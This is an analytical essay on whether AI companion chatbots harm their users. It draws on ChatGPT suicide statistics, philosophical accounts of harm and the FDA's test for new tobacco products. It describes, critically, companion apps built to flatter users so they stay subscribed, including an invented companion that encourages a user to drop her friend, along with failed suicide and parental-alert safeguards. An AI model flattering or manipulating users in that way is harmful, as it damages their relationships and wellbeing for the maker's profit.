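In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent (*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025)). The same share, including some of the same people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), from February, gives no new estimate but puts weekly users at more than 900 million. At the October rate, about 1.35 million of them would show signs of suicidal planning or intent each week.

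OpenAI warns that such conversations are hard to detect and that its system raises false alarms. When an event is rare, even a very accurate system can raise many false alarms. If 0.10% of users were suicidal, and the system caught 80% of them while wrongly flagging 0.07% of everyone else, it would report 0.15%, and nearly half of the users it flagged would not be suicidal.

Comparing this figure with the rate in the general population is difficult because the result depends on how long a suicidal crisis lasts, which neither source measures. In the US government's National Survey on Drug Use and Health for 2023, 5.0% of adults had seriously considered suicide in the past year and 1.4% had made a plan. OpenAI's figure covers only a week. If each person who made a plan was in crisis for one week, about 0.03% of adults would be in crisis in a typical week, a fifth of OpenAI's figure. If the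 crisis lasted five or six weeks, the weekly share would be about 0.15%, the same as OpenAI's. ChatGPT's users are also spread across the world, and many suicidal people who use it never mention how they feel.

Neither a perfect match nor a higher rate would show whether ChatGPT harms its users, because the rate mostly reflects how many people arrive with suicidal thoughts, not how the conversations affect them. Imagine two chatbots with a million users each, 1,500 of whom are suicidal. The first helps half of them recover within a week, and 750 other people in crisis start using it because they have heard that it helps. The second helps nobody, and the same 1,500 return. Both companies would report a rate of 0.15% every week.

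The evidence on how the chatbot responds is more useful. In difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o. This comparison of two designs suggests that GPT-4o could have been considerably safer, but not that OpenAI knew how to make it safer by April 2025. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. They also judged only the answers, and nobody has published what happened to the users.

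In October 2026 OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT, and Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, described a failure in another safeguard, the system meant to tell parents when a child is in danger. An alert can matter more than a good reply from the chatbot because it brings in someone who can act.

### Where else a person in crisis might turn

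For many people with suicidal thoughts, the alternative to telling a chatbot is telling nobody. Hallford and colleagues (2023), in *Disclosure of suicidal ideation and behaviours*, pooled earlier studies and found that about 46% of people with suicidal thoughts or behaviour had disclosed them to anyone. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided in ChatGPT but not in her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Comparing ChatGPT with the people she could have told would be misleading, because she didn't tell them. But it's impossible to know whether she would also have kept silent without ChatGPT, or whether confiding in it relieved enough pressure to keep her from telling someone who could have intervened.

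Crisis lines are the alternative that chatbots usually recommend. In *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes*, Gould, Kalafat and colleagues (2007) studied 1,085 suicidal callers to American centres. The callers' intent to die fell during the call, and their hopelessness continued to fall over the following weeks. Nearly 12% of those reached at follow-up said unprompted that the call had stopped them from harming or killing themselves. The study had no control group, and people often call at their worst moment, so some would have felt better anyway. Still, a counsellor can arrange an emergency response, which most chatbots cannot.

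Search engines offer less comfort than chatbots and have fewer safeguards against a determined user. For *Suicide and the internet* (2008), Biddle, Donovan and colleagues entered typical queries into four search engines. About a fifth of the results led to sites dedicated to suicide, and half of those encouraged or facilitated it. Only 13% led to sites focused on prevention or support. Search companies have since put crisis lines at the top of many results, so today's results are probably better than the study suggests. Unlike a chatbot, a page of results can't hold a conversation, so it can't offer users sympathy or talk them further into despair.

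Forums range from careful peer support to groups that encourage people to die. Marchant and colleagues (2017) reviewed 46 studies of young people's internet use and self-harm, and found reports of crisis support and reduced isolation, but also of contagion and the normalising of self-harm. Dunlop, More and Romer (2011), in *Where do youth learn about suicides on the Internet*, followed 719 Americans aged 14 to 24. Those who had come across suicides in online discussion forums had more suicidal thoughts a year later, whereas those who had learned of them on social networks did not. Young people who were already getting worse may have sought out the forums, so this is weak evidence that the forums caused the thoughts. A 2021 New York Times investigation provided more direct evidence against explicitly pro-suicide forums, linking one to at least 45 deaths.

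A chatbot that keeps someone away from a forum like that may save a life, even if its support is mediocre. But people can use both, just as many smokers vape without giving up cigarettes. A company that claims its chatbot replaces the forum needs evidence that the chatbot's users spend less time there.

*Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known evidence that an AI companion can prevent suicide. The researchers surveyed 1,006 students who had used Replika for at least a month. Thirty of them, or 3%, said without being asked directly that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. About 23% reported that Replika had encouraged their human relationships, and 8% that it had displaced them.

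The 3% is not comparable to the 12% of crisis-line callers who said much the same, because all of the callers were suicidal and most of the students probably were not. The students' answers are also some evidence because they were unprompted. But someone who says Replika saved them is guessing what would have happened without it. They might have called a friend, or the crisis might have passed by morning.

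The choice of participants is a bigger weakness. The survey left out anyone who had died, and anyone who tried Replika, felt worse and deleted it within a month. It could therefore include people who credit the app with saving them but not those it failed. The students also used the app in 2021, when its replies were partly scripted, so even an accurate rescue rate would not apply to the models people use now. A better study would enrol at-risk people before they started using a companion, randomly assign some to a version that connects them to a human counsellor, and follow everyone up, including those who stopped using it.

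## Whether a worse alternative excuses the maker

A company might have harmed a user or acted wrongly even if it could prove that the user would have done something worse without its companion. Whether it did depends partly on what counts as harm, which philosophers dispute, and partly on what else the company could have done.

In an invented case, Dana is lonely and has one close friend. She starts using a companion app that flatters its users to keep them subscribed. When she complains about the friend, the app agrees that she deserves better, and she stops returning the friend's calls. Without the app, she would have joined an online forum whose members would have talked her into both dropping the friend and quitting her job. The table scores her wellbeing over the following year in four versions of events.

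| What happens | Friend | Job | Wellbeing out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana uses the companion as sold | loses | keeps | 4 |
| There is no companion, so she joins the forum | loses | loses | 2 |
| She uses a version that does not flatter | keeps | keeps | 6 |
| Neither the companion nor the forum exists | keeps | keeps | 5 |

### Harm as being worse off than otherwise

On the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms someone if they would have been better off, on the whole, without it. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg held an influential version of this view, and Justin Klocksiem defends the account in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012). Applying it means comparing how the person fares in the real world with how they fare in the most similar possible world where the event did not happen.

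The verdict on Dana depends on which event one imagines had not happened. Without the sale of the companion, she would have scored 2 instead of 4, so the sale benefited her. But she would have scored 6 without the flattery, so the flattery harmed her. Both verdicts can be true, just as a surgeon can save a patient's life and also harm the patient by leaving a swab inside.

The account has trouble with preemption, where one cause does damage that another would otherwise have done. Ben Bradley, who rejects the account in *Doing Away with Harm* (2012), imagines that Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. Batman would have been no better off without the heart attack, so the account implies that it did not harm him, which Bradley finds hard to believe. Dana's company relies on the same implication when it points out that the forum would also have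 led her to lose the friend.

Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, builds on Klocksiem's reply, which separates overall harm from pro tanto harm, or harm in some respect. Life-saving surgery harms the patient by cutting them open but benefits them overall. Similarly, the heart attack has harmful features but may leave Batman no worse off overall, and if he had known he was about to die either way, he would have had little reason to care how. Dana's loss of her friend is a pro tanto harm even if the companion was better for her than the forum. Hanna adds that the harm of invasive surgery is a reason to develop gentler methods, and can make the surgery wrong if a gentler method is available. So a company that accepts this defence of the account still has to explain why it used flattery.

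Bradley answers this reply with a case from Alastair Norcross. A man named Knight flies into a rage and chokes a philosopher. Knight has been learning to manage his anger, and without those lessons he would have dismembered the philosopher. The account implies that the choking was a benefit overall. Hanna agrees that this is unacceptable if Knight was free to do neither, and proposes that free acts instead be compared with a world in which the person performs no act of that type. The type depends on the person's more basic intention, which in Knight's case was to hurt the philosopher.

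Under Hanna's revision, a company could not excuse a manipulative companion by saying it had nearly released a worse one. The forum would still count in the comparison, because Hanna keeps the original verdict when the worse alternative would have come from someone else.

The other standard objection concerns failing to benefit. Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been better off if Batman had not changed his mind, so the account seems to imply that Batman harmed him. Bradley thinks Batman merely failed to benefit him. Klocksiem replies that the answer depends on how close the better outcome was. We tend to call it a harm if someone stepped in to prevent an outcome that was about to happen, and a failure to benefit if someone would have had to step in to bring the outcome about. Hanna accepts that Batman harmed Robin slightly, provided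 that Batman really would have handed over the clubs.

By Klocksiem's test, a company that built a safeguard and removed it before launch has probably harmed its users, while one that never thought of the safeguard has probably only failed to benefit them. The Raine family alleges that OpenAI replaced an earlier rule against discussing suicide, which would be a case of the first kind. But the test is a poor way to assign blame, because it favours the company that gave safety the least thought. A fair standard has to include what companies should have considered.

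### Harm as being in a bad state

Seana Shiffrin and Elizabeth Harman reject the comparison. On their non-comparative view, harming someone means causing them to be in a bad state, whatever would have happened otherwise. Harman's examples are mostly bodily, such as pain, disease and early death. Shiffrin's definition is broader and covers conditions that put a person's circumstances seriously at odds with their will. Under that definition, if Dana wants a friend and the companion has left her without one, it has harmed her regardless of the forum.

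Preemption, where someone else would have caused the same harm anyway, is not a problem for this view. In *Harm and Its Moral Significance*, Shiffrin (2012) holds that killing an innocent person is wrong even if somebody else would kill them immediately afterwards. She does allow comparisons to guide choices. If someone is forced to harm one of two people, and one of them will suffer the harm anyway, that is a reason to spare the other.

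Shiffrin also discusses a case in which Jones shoots Black, who would have suffered a greater harm if he had not. If Jones meant to spare Black that greater harm, he has harmed her but deserves no criticism. If he simply wanted her to suffer, we would condemn him, even though the shooting left her better off. On Shiffrin's view, someone trying to protect Dana from the forum might have been justified in doing her a lesser harm, but the company that flattered Dana was not, because it did so for the subscription money.

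Rabenberg (2015), in another paper called *Harm*, objects that people can become better off without becoming well off. Suppose a magician replaces a torn-off arm with one that hurts whenever its owner raises it. The magician has caused a bad state, but it would be absurd to call this harm. Harm reduction often leaves people better off but not well off, too. A smoker who switches to vaping may have an irritated throat, and an isolated person with an AI companion may still be lonely.

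Harman replies that in such cases the benefactor has prevented a worse state and has not caused the bad one. This is convincing for the isolated person, who was lonely before using the companion, but less so for the magician, because the defective arm is new.

According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Seana Shiffrin, ‘Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm’*, lecture notes on her 1999 paper, Shiffrin thinks people may generally inflict a lesser harm to prevent a greater one, but not to provide a pure benefit, meaning one that does not consist in preventing harm. Feinberg had compared such cases to a rescuer who breaks a drowning person's arm while pulling them out. Shiffrin contrasts this with a rich man who gives away gold bricks by dropping them from a balloon. One breaks a man's arm, and she thinks the injured man may demand compensation even though he gets to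 keep the gold.

This distinction matters because users of AI companions have different needs. Some are in despair and may need protection from something worse, but the most common reason for use in Muldoon and Mullally's survey was curiosity. For a curious user with no pressing need, entertainment is a pure benefit, which on Shiffrin's view would not easily justify damage to a friendship. Unlike the man under the balloon, who was never asked, a user chooses to open the app, but that choice is only a partial answer if the user doesn't know that the app is built to flatter.

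Shiffrin's definition has a weakness that matters especially for products that can change what people want. Rabenberg imagines a genius whose brain injury leaves them with average intelligence and average desires. Their circumstances no longer conflict with their will, yet the injury has plainly harmed them. If the companion also persuades Dana that she never needed friends, it is hard to identify a harm on Shiffrin's account, even though the manipulation has worked completely. A defender could reply that Dana would object if she understood what had happened. The comparative account doesn't need this reply, because Dana would still have been better off with the version that did not flatter her.

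*A Causal Analysis of Harm* quotes Bradley's conclusion that attempts to explain harm are "a mess". Both sides can still accept every score in Dana's table, though they disagree about which differences to call harm. We can judge the company before they settle that disagreement.

### If we don't, someone else will

A company can also argue that if it stops selling flattering companions, a competitor may supply them instead. Bernard Williams's example of George, retold in the University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”*, tests this kind of argument. George is a newly qualified chemist with poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. The work will go ahead without him, and whoever takes the post instead will probably pursue it with more zeal.

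If only consequences matter, it seems George should accept. Williams thought this reasoning inadequate. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2019) summarises his objection that it makes people responsible for what others do and is incompatible with keeping their integrity.

Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of a 1975 paper, takes the argument more seriously. If an act makes no difference, Glover sees no reason based on consequences to avoid it. But taking a job can still make a difference even if someone else would have taken it. The scientist could have done useful research instead. Accepting the job also gives the work some respectability among colleagues and makes the scientist's later criticism of it look hypocritical. Glover also describes spirals, in which each person who joins or leaves a practice makes others more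 likely to follow.

Glover admits that these side effects will not always be enough to justify refusing. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other offers might do no harm by accepting. Some people would still refuse, on the principle that even if evil comes into the world, it must not come through them. Glover suspects that they are keeping their hands clean in a way that leaves other people worse off, but thinks we can admire their character while rejecting their decision.

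A large AI company is rarely in the obscure scientist's position, because its choices can influence its competitors. They may have to flatter their users if it does, but it can also show them that a less flattering companion sells.

Sometimes each contribution is too small for anyone to notice. In Glover's example, 100 bandits raid a village where 100 people each have a bowl of 100 beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice losing one bean, but they all lose their lunch. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm, which amounts to one lunch. Similarly, if a dozen apps each take a few minutes a week from a group of friends, no maker can escape responsibility by showing that its own app's share is imperceptible.

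In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either shot alone would have been fatal. Neither made the victim worse off, given what the other did, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither acted wrongly. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone. The people responsible are the smallest group who could have spared the victim if they had all acted differently. Two rival companies selling AI companions that flatter their users may be in this position. Each can truthfully say that its users would have been flattered anyway, but together they have left those users without a better choice.

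Two more of Parfit's cases are relevant to harm reduction. In one, X tricks a man into drinking poison that will soon kill him painfully, and Y then kills him painlessly before it takes effect. Y spares him pain but still acts wrongly, because X and Y together cause his death. In the other, X again poisons the man, and Y can save someone else's life only by doing something that will also kill the man at once. Y does it because the man is about to die anyway. Parfit thinks Y acts rightly and X alone is responsible, since Y would not have killed the man if X had not poisoned him.

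A doctor who gives a smoker an e-cigarette is like Y in the second case, since the doctor exposes the patient to vapour only because the patient smokes. Dana's company is more like Y in the first case, because it would have sold her the same flattering companion if the forum had never existed, and she would have been better off with neither the companion nor the forum. To use Parfit's second case as a defence, the company would have to show that it flattered her because of the forum and had no gentler way to keep her out of it.

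Replaceability weakens a reason that rests only on the outcome, to the extent that the replacement is likely and at least as bad. Suppose the company considers withdrawing its app but is unsure whether Dana would find the forum. She scores 4 now, and would score 2 if she found the forum and 5 if she did not. Withdrawing the app would leave her worse off on average if the chance that she finds the forum is more than one in three. But even if she were certain to find it, this would be an argument only against withdrawing the app. If she would have stayed with a version that did not flatter, the forum gives the company no reason to flatter her.

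The same reasoning reduces the credit a company can take. Parfit describes a choice between saving one person's life, which someone else would certainly save otherwise, and saving another person's arm, which nobody else can save. The right choice is to save the arm. Likewise, if a telephone befriending scheme would have kept Dana out of the forum, the company cannot take credit for doing so.

### The better-designed version

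Knox and colleagues count people as harmed if they are worse off than "in either of these counterfactual worlds", meaning no companion or a better-designed one. "Either" could mean "both" here, as it does in "taller than either parent", so that a companion would be harmful only if it were worse than both alternatives. But their jealous companion counts as harmful just for doing worse than a responsible design, so being worse than one alternative is enough. A companion therefore has to do at least as well as the better of the two. Dana's companion scores 4 and would pass if it only had to match the forum's 2, but it fails because the better design scores 6.

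The definition can also count a companion as harmful even when no one could have designed it better. A user with a busy social life might score 7 without a companion and 6 with the best one possible. The companion has harmed this user, but its designers may have done nothing wrong. Criticism would have to focus on whether the company marketed it to people who were better off without it.

Comparing a companion with a better-designed one departs from the usual counterfactual comparative account, which compares what happened with the closest world without the act. If Dana's company had not flattered her, it might have made her feel guilty for logging off, and that could be the closest world without flattery. Knox and colleagues instead ask what a more responsible designer would have done. This is closer to Norcross's view, as Hanna describes it, that an act harms someone if they would have been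 better off under the appropriate alternative, and that the context of the conversation determines which alternative is appropriate. Thieme, in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, also argues that only some alternatives are relevant to a given question.

Bradley objects that harm would lose its importance if it depended on the comparison speakers had in mind. This objection has less force for AI companions if they are judged against an independent standard, such as safeguards that competitors already use or that the company once had. Otherwise, a critic can always imagine a slightly better product and call the difference harm.

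A maker can fail this test while improving on what people had before, because a benefit doesn't excuse avoidable damage. If Feinberg's rescuer had to break the swimmer's arm to save them, the swimmer has no complaint. If the rescuer broke it through carelessness, the swimmer can reasonably complain about the arm, even though they are far better off than if they had drowned.

### The harm-reduction reply

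Defenders of harm reduction worry that if companies have to match the best companion anyone can imagine, some will stop selling companions, and their users will be left with the forum. The American flavour bans probably had a similar effect, leading some young people to smoke. Needle exchanges, by comparison, don't have to cure addiction before they hand out syringes.

This is a good argument against demanding perfection, but harm reduction does not require people to accept careless products. A needle exchange that failed to sterilise its syringes properly could not excuse itself because others in circulation were dirtier. Britain encourages smokers to switch to vaping but also limits the nicotine in vapes. The better-designed version should therefore include only safeguards that the maker could add at reasonable cost without driving users to something worse.

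That last condition is difficult because users may like the features that harm them. Most people in Ibrahim and colleagues' comparison preferred the sycophantic AI. Knox and colleagues list designing for what users want in the moment among the causes of harm, and compare it to giving a cigarette to someone who craves one but wants to quit. A company can be wrong to exploit such a craving, but a safer companion protects only the people who keep using it.

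Suppose a law bans flattery, and a share *s* of users like Dana stay with the safer version while the rest go to the forum. Their average score is 6*s* + 2(1 − *s*), or 2 + 4*s*, which is higher than the current 4 only if more than half stay. If three-quarters stay, the average rises to 5. If only a quarter stay, it falls to 3, and the legislature would do better to deal with the forum first or find a rule that drives fewer people away.

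Judgements about the product, the maker's conduct and the policy can therefore differ. If the forum is the realistic alternative for most users, the companion may do more good than harm on average, despite its flattery. The company may still deserve blame if it chose flattery for profit and never asked whether a safer version would keep its users. If only a quarter of users would stay with a safer version, banning flattery would do more harm than good. But a company that didn't know this when it designed the app cannot claim to have flattered people for their own protection.

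## The US test for new tobacco products, applied to a companion app

A company that wants to sell a new tobacco product in the United States must first persuade the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". Congress set this test in the Tobacco Control Act of 2009, and the FDA has applied it to e-cigarettes since 2016. AI companions face no such test, but the FDA's experience suggests how one might work and what could go wrong.

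### Smokers who stop and non-smokers who start

The FDA must weigh the risks and benefits to the whole population, including people who never use the product. In particular, it must consider how likely existing tobacco users are to stop and how likely non-users are to start. *VDX Distro, Incorporated v. United States Food & Drug Administration* (2026), a federal appeals ruling from the Fifth Circuit, describes the aim as having as many smokers as possible quit and as few non-smokers as possible start. These are the gains and losses in the formula for net effect per user, added up across the population.

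Lindblom (2020), in *What Is “Appropriate for the Protection of the Public Health”*, argues that only the net effect on the population's health counts, so the FDA does not have to put protecting young people ahead of helping adult smokers. But the test is also vague about how large or how likely a net gain must be. Suppose a new vape has a 60% chance of preventing 1,000 deaths and a 40% chance of causing 1,000. According to Lindblom, who used to direct policy at the FDA's tobacco centre, the Act leaves decisions about such products almost entirely to the agency.

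The Act is clearer about the burden of proof, which it places on the company. The FDA must refuse a product if the company has not shown that it meets the test, so a vape whose net effect is unknown should stay off the market. An AI companion whose net effect is unknown stays on sale until someone proves that it does harm. Cigarettes already on sale before 15 February 2007 don't count as new, so they never had to pass the test, even though they are the most harmful product in the comparison.

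### Why most flavoured vapes failed

Makers of e-cigarettes already on sale had until September 2020 to apply, and the FDA received applications for more than 6 million products. By January 2025 it had authorised 30 tobacco-flavoured e-cigarettes, 4 menthol ones and none in sweet flavours, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Supreme Court Decisions Related to E-Cigarette Regulation* (2025).

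Sweet-flavoured vapes failed because the FDA compared them with tobacco-flavoured vapes as well as with cigarettes. Suppose 10 in 100 smokers switch completely when they try a tobacco-flavoured vape, and the same number switch with a strawberry one. Strawberry attracts more teenagers, so allowing it adds a risk without helping more smokers. If 14 in 100 switched with strawberry, the FDA could weigh the four extra switchers against the extra teenagers. Courts call this the comparative-efficacy standard. It resembles a comparison with a better-designed version, because the alternative is a similar product that is less risky for young people.

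The reasoning is sound if the tobacco-flavoured vape is what smokers would otherwise use. A trial that gives each smoker one flavour or the other can't show how many would never buy a tobacco-flavoured vape. Young people have other options too. The FDA warned that after it cracked down on flavoured cartridges, many young people turned to disposable vapes in the same flavours.

Applicants also complained that they learned too late what evidence they needed. The FDA had said in its published guidance that it did not expect long-term studies. In July 2021, after the application deadline, it said in an internal memo that it would probably refuse any flavoured product without a randomised trial or a study following users over time. In August, a second memo allowed other evidence if it reliably compared how many users of each flavour switched or cut down over time.

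In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*, two companies challenged the FDA's refusal to authorize their flavored vaping liquids. The Fifth Circuit held that the FDA had changed its requirements without fair warning. In April 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected most of that ruling because it found the refusals consistent enough with the FDA's guidance. The FDA had not read the companies' plans for keeping their products away from children, and the Court sent the case back for the Fifth Circuit to decide whether that error mattered. A lawyer for the companies, quoted in Good Morning America's *Unanimous Supreme Court upholds FDA block of flavored vapes*, said they still believed in the "great harm reduction potential" of their products.

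The Supreme Court did not decide whether the FDA should have consulted the public before adopting its standard. In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit upheld the refusal of VDX's menthol products, ruling that the Tobacco Control Act did not require a consultation. Two months later, another panel of the same court ruled that a more general law, the Administrative Procedure Act, required one. This second panel cancelled the refusals in seven combined cases and told the FDA to rethink the standard, adopt it properly or find another lawful course. LAW.co's *Vertigo Vapor, L.L.C. v. FDA* (2026) reproduces the panel's opinion, which is better known as *NicQuid v. FDA*.

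*Fifth Circuit Rejects FDA’s Regulatory Bait-And-Switch* (2026), from the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, welcomed the ruling and accused the FDA of regulating through "secret memos". But the judges objected to how the FDA had adopted the comparison, not to the comparison itself. Even Continuum of Risk's *Fifth Circuit Vacates FDA PMTA Denials, Reinforces APA Limits on Informal Adjudication*, written by the law firm that won the case, makes this clear and notes that the products still have no authorisation. A company can't design a study to meet a standard it first reads about in a refusal letter, so anyone who wants to assess AI companions this way should first publish what evidence they will require.

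### Juul, Glas and the age lock

In July 2025 the FDA authorised tobacco and menthol vapes from Juul, the company that many Americans associate with the rise in teenage vaping. *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (Associated Press, on ABC News, 2026) describes a memo of more than 90 pages on the menthol products, with data from research involving 50,000 people. Juul passed the comparison between the two flavours because adults who used menthol were significantly more likely to cut down or quit smoking than those who used tobacco flavour.

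The next major decision did not depend on that comparison. In May, the FDA (2026) authorised four products from a small company, Glas, including the first in flavours other than tobacco and menthol. Buyers must prove their age with government identification and pair the vape with a phone. The vape stops working when it is away from the phone, and an app runs random biometric checks on who is using it. In the company's tests, most adults aged 21 and over completed the age check, while younger people could not.

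According to the Associated Press, smokers who tried Glas vapes were much more likely to switch completely over three months, but the mango and blueberry flavours did not do significantly better than the tobacco flavour. The FDA decided that Glas "did not have to demonstrate added adult benefit" because young people were unlikely to use the products. This follows because the extra benefit to adults is only needed to offset an extra risk to the young.

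Whether the decision was right depends on how well the lock works outside a test. The FDA had earlier dismissed NicQuid's proposed sales restrictions because young people get hold of vapes anyway. A lock on the device is harder to get around than a sales restriction, and the FDA did require Glas to measure how well its precautions work and report the results. The published six-page memo on Glas does not include the number of smokers the company studied, and a small study could easily miss a real difference between flavours, in either direction.

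The American Cancer Society Cancer Action Network objected to the decision (*FDA’s Authorization of New Flavored E-Cigarette Products Threatens Progress in the Fight*, 2026), and ten Democratic senators called it "shortsighted and reckless". The FDA has still continued to authorise vapes with age checks, including a new device, Juul2, in August (CBS News, *Juul can sell updated e-cigarette with age-verification system, FDA says*).

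Both sides have also gone to court over products that the FDA has not finished reviewing. Paediatricians, health groups and parents are suing over a policy that lets some of these vapes onto the market (Law360's *Parents, Docs Sue FDA Over E-Cig Enforcement Guidance*). Subsidiaries of the tobacco companies Altria and R.J. Reynolds complain that reviews run years past the legal deadline while illegal Chinese products flood the market (Law360's *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule*). If they are right about the illegal products, many young people who can't buy an authorised flavoured vape will buy an unauthorised one, and the FDA's test provides little information about what they actually use.

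### An app with 1,000 users

A hypothetical companion app with 1,000 users shows how the test might work outside tobacco. In a survey, the users say what they would do without the app. The table gives the app's effect on each user's wellbeing compared with that alternative, under two estimates of how many users would choose each alternative.

| What users would otherwise do | Effect of the app per user | Users (first estimate) | Total effect | Users (second estimate) | Total effect |
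|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scroll social media | +0.5 | 500 | +250 | 600 | +300 |
| Be alone | +1 | 200 | +200 | 200 | +200 |
| See people | −2 | 300 | −600 | 200 | −400 |
| All users | | 1,000 | **−150** | 1,000 | **+100** |

The first two groups are like smokers who switch to vaping, and the third is like teenagers who would never have used nicotine. Under the first estimate, the app does more harm than good. Under the second, 100 of the people who were expected to see friends without the app would scroll instead, so the same app does more good than harm.

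Each person who moves between those groups changes the total by 2.5 points, so moving only 60 people would bring the first total up to zero. If a random survey of 200 users found that 30% would otherwise see people, the margin of error would be about six percentage points. The total could then be either positive or negative, even if everyone answered accurately.

The app would probably fail the FDA's test because its maker could not show a benefit. A regulator who wanted only the best expected result would allow it if the second estimate had more than a 60% chance of being right. Under current rules for companions, the app stays on sale either way.

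Now suppose the company could have built a safer version worth 0.3 points more to every user. With 1,000 users, that version would score 300 points higher than the existing app under both estimates, for totals of +150 under the first and +400 under the second.

These scores assume that everyone keeps using the safer version. If some users drop it and go back to what they would otherwise have done, the app's effect on them is zero. Under the first estimate, the safer version scores better even if everyone leaves, because zero is better than −150. Under the second, it scores better if more than a quarter of users stay and those who leave are typical of the rest. A company that objects to a safeguard because users would leave therefore needs to estimate how many would leave and what they would do instead.

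### Minors, heavy users and rare disasters

The second estimate's total of +100 can include a group that the app harms. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 users are minors, of whom 60 would otherwise see people, 30 would scroll and 10 would be alone. Their total is −95, while the adults' total is +195. An effective age lock would therefore nearly double the app's benefit. This is the best argument for an age lock, and readers would not see it if the company published only the overall total.

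Heavy users need their own line in the table because the effect per user may be very different for them. If the 50 heaviest users each lose 3 points more than the table assumes, the total falls by 150, from a net benefit of 100 to a net loss of 50. The trials that assigned people 5 to 15 minutes of chat a day could not detect such a loss.

Rare disasters are even easier to miss. If one user in 10,000 suffers a catastrophe worth 1,000 points, the expected loss among 1,000 users is 100 points, which cancels the benefit. But a study of 1,000 users would have about a 90% chance of including no such cases. Even if there are none, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 1,000, 30 times the rate in this example. Assessors therefore have to look for severe harm elsewhere, such as in incident reports, crisis services and court records.

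Keeping severe harms on a separate line also lets readers decide for themselves how much weight to give them.

### Where companions differ from e-cigarettes

The two likelihoods are useful to the FDA because it knows that smoking is extremely harmful. If a smoker switches completely to a vape, the FDA can be confident that this is an improvement even if it doesn't know whether vaping is 5% or 30% as harmful as smoking. Nobody can be that confident about a person who switches to an AI companion, because the companion may have replaced something good.

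Taking up a companion is not a harm in itself, either. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. They looked for 14 behaviours linked to emotional overreliance, such as repeatedly seeking reassurance, and, separately, for signs of harm from the relationship. They found at least one of the behaviours in 63.2% of the conversations, but visible harm in only 10.5%. An assessor who counted every reliant user as harmed, as the FDA counts every new nicotine user as a harm, would greatly overstate the harm visible in these transcripts.

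The transcripts probably don't show all the harm, though. A user who has stopped seeing a friend may never mention it to the chatbot, and people with the most distressing conversations may be the least willing to donate them. Still, the study is a good reason to measure reliance and harm separately.

Tobacco researchers also have biomarkers, but there is none for a weakened friendship. Questionnaires can measure loneliness, but Knox and colleagues also list deception and reduced autonomy among the basic harms companions might do, and someone whose companion has deceived them may report feeling very well. A total based on wellbeing would then count the deception as a benefit.

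Companion apps change too quickly for this kind of review. The FDA authorises particular products, such as a Glas pod with 50 milligrams of nicotine per millilitre, and a changed product may need a new authorisation. Glas applied in 2021 and received authorisation in 2026. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and had retired it from ChatGPT by February 2026. Companion makers can also change a model's personality in an afternoon, so a five-year review would assess a product that no longer existed. It would make more sense to review the maker's method of testing and to require a new assessment whenever an update changes how the companion treats its users.

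Companies also hold most of the evidence. Tobacco researchers can buy sales records and use public surveys such as PATH. Nguyen and colleagues had to rely on users to share their conversations. Of 303 people in the original survey, 167 agreed, and 37 of those supplied only screenshots. A company has complete logs, knows how long each person stays, and can randomly assign users to different versions of its app. It still can't see what users do when they close the app, so even a cooperative company would need to survey them or pay some of them to stop using it.

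### What an assessment should state

The FDA's disputes and the invented app suggest six things that any published assessment of a companion should include:

- **Comparator:** whether the companion is being judged against nothing, what users would otherwise do, or a safer version.
- **Mix of alternatives:** the share of users who would do each thing, and whether the evidence comes from a deactivation experiment, a ban, a survey or a guess.
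- **Subgroups:** separate results for minors and heavy users, and a separate account of severe harms.
- **Time span:** how long the researchers followed people, including those who stopped using the product.
- **Sensitivity:** how far the mix or the effects would have to change to reverse the conclusion.
- **Funding and data:** who paid for the work, who held the data and whether outsiders could check it.

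Funding is on the list because readers need to know about it, but company research can still be useful. The FDA relies heavily on studies that applicants submit, and Juul's long file is more useful to an outsider than a short one on Glas.

OpenAI's figures from October 2025 meet only part of this standard. The company estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed heightened attachment. It also reported that, in difficult conversations suggesting emotional reliance, clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable answers from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o. Comparing the two models is the right way to judge whether the newer one responds better, but the figures don't include an estimate of what attached users would otherwise do.

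The 0.15% is also hard to compare with Nguyen and colleagues' 63.2%. OpenAI counted people with signs of strong attachment among everyone who used a general assistant in a given week, while Nguyen's team counted companion app users' conversations that showed at least one of 14 behaviours. Neither figure is a rate of harm. Companies could at least use a common definition, since Nguyen and colleagues found that freely available language models could detect 12 of the 14 behaviours satisfactorily, though they are less sure about behaviours that few of their users showed.

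AI companies have more experience comparing a model with an alternative when they assess dangerous capabilities. They look at marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. For example, to estimate how much a chatbot would help someone make a biological weapon, researchers can give two groups the same harmless stand-in tasks. Both groups can use the internet, but only one can use the chatbot. The difference in their success shows how much the chatbot helped.

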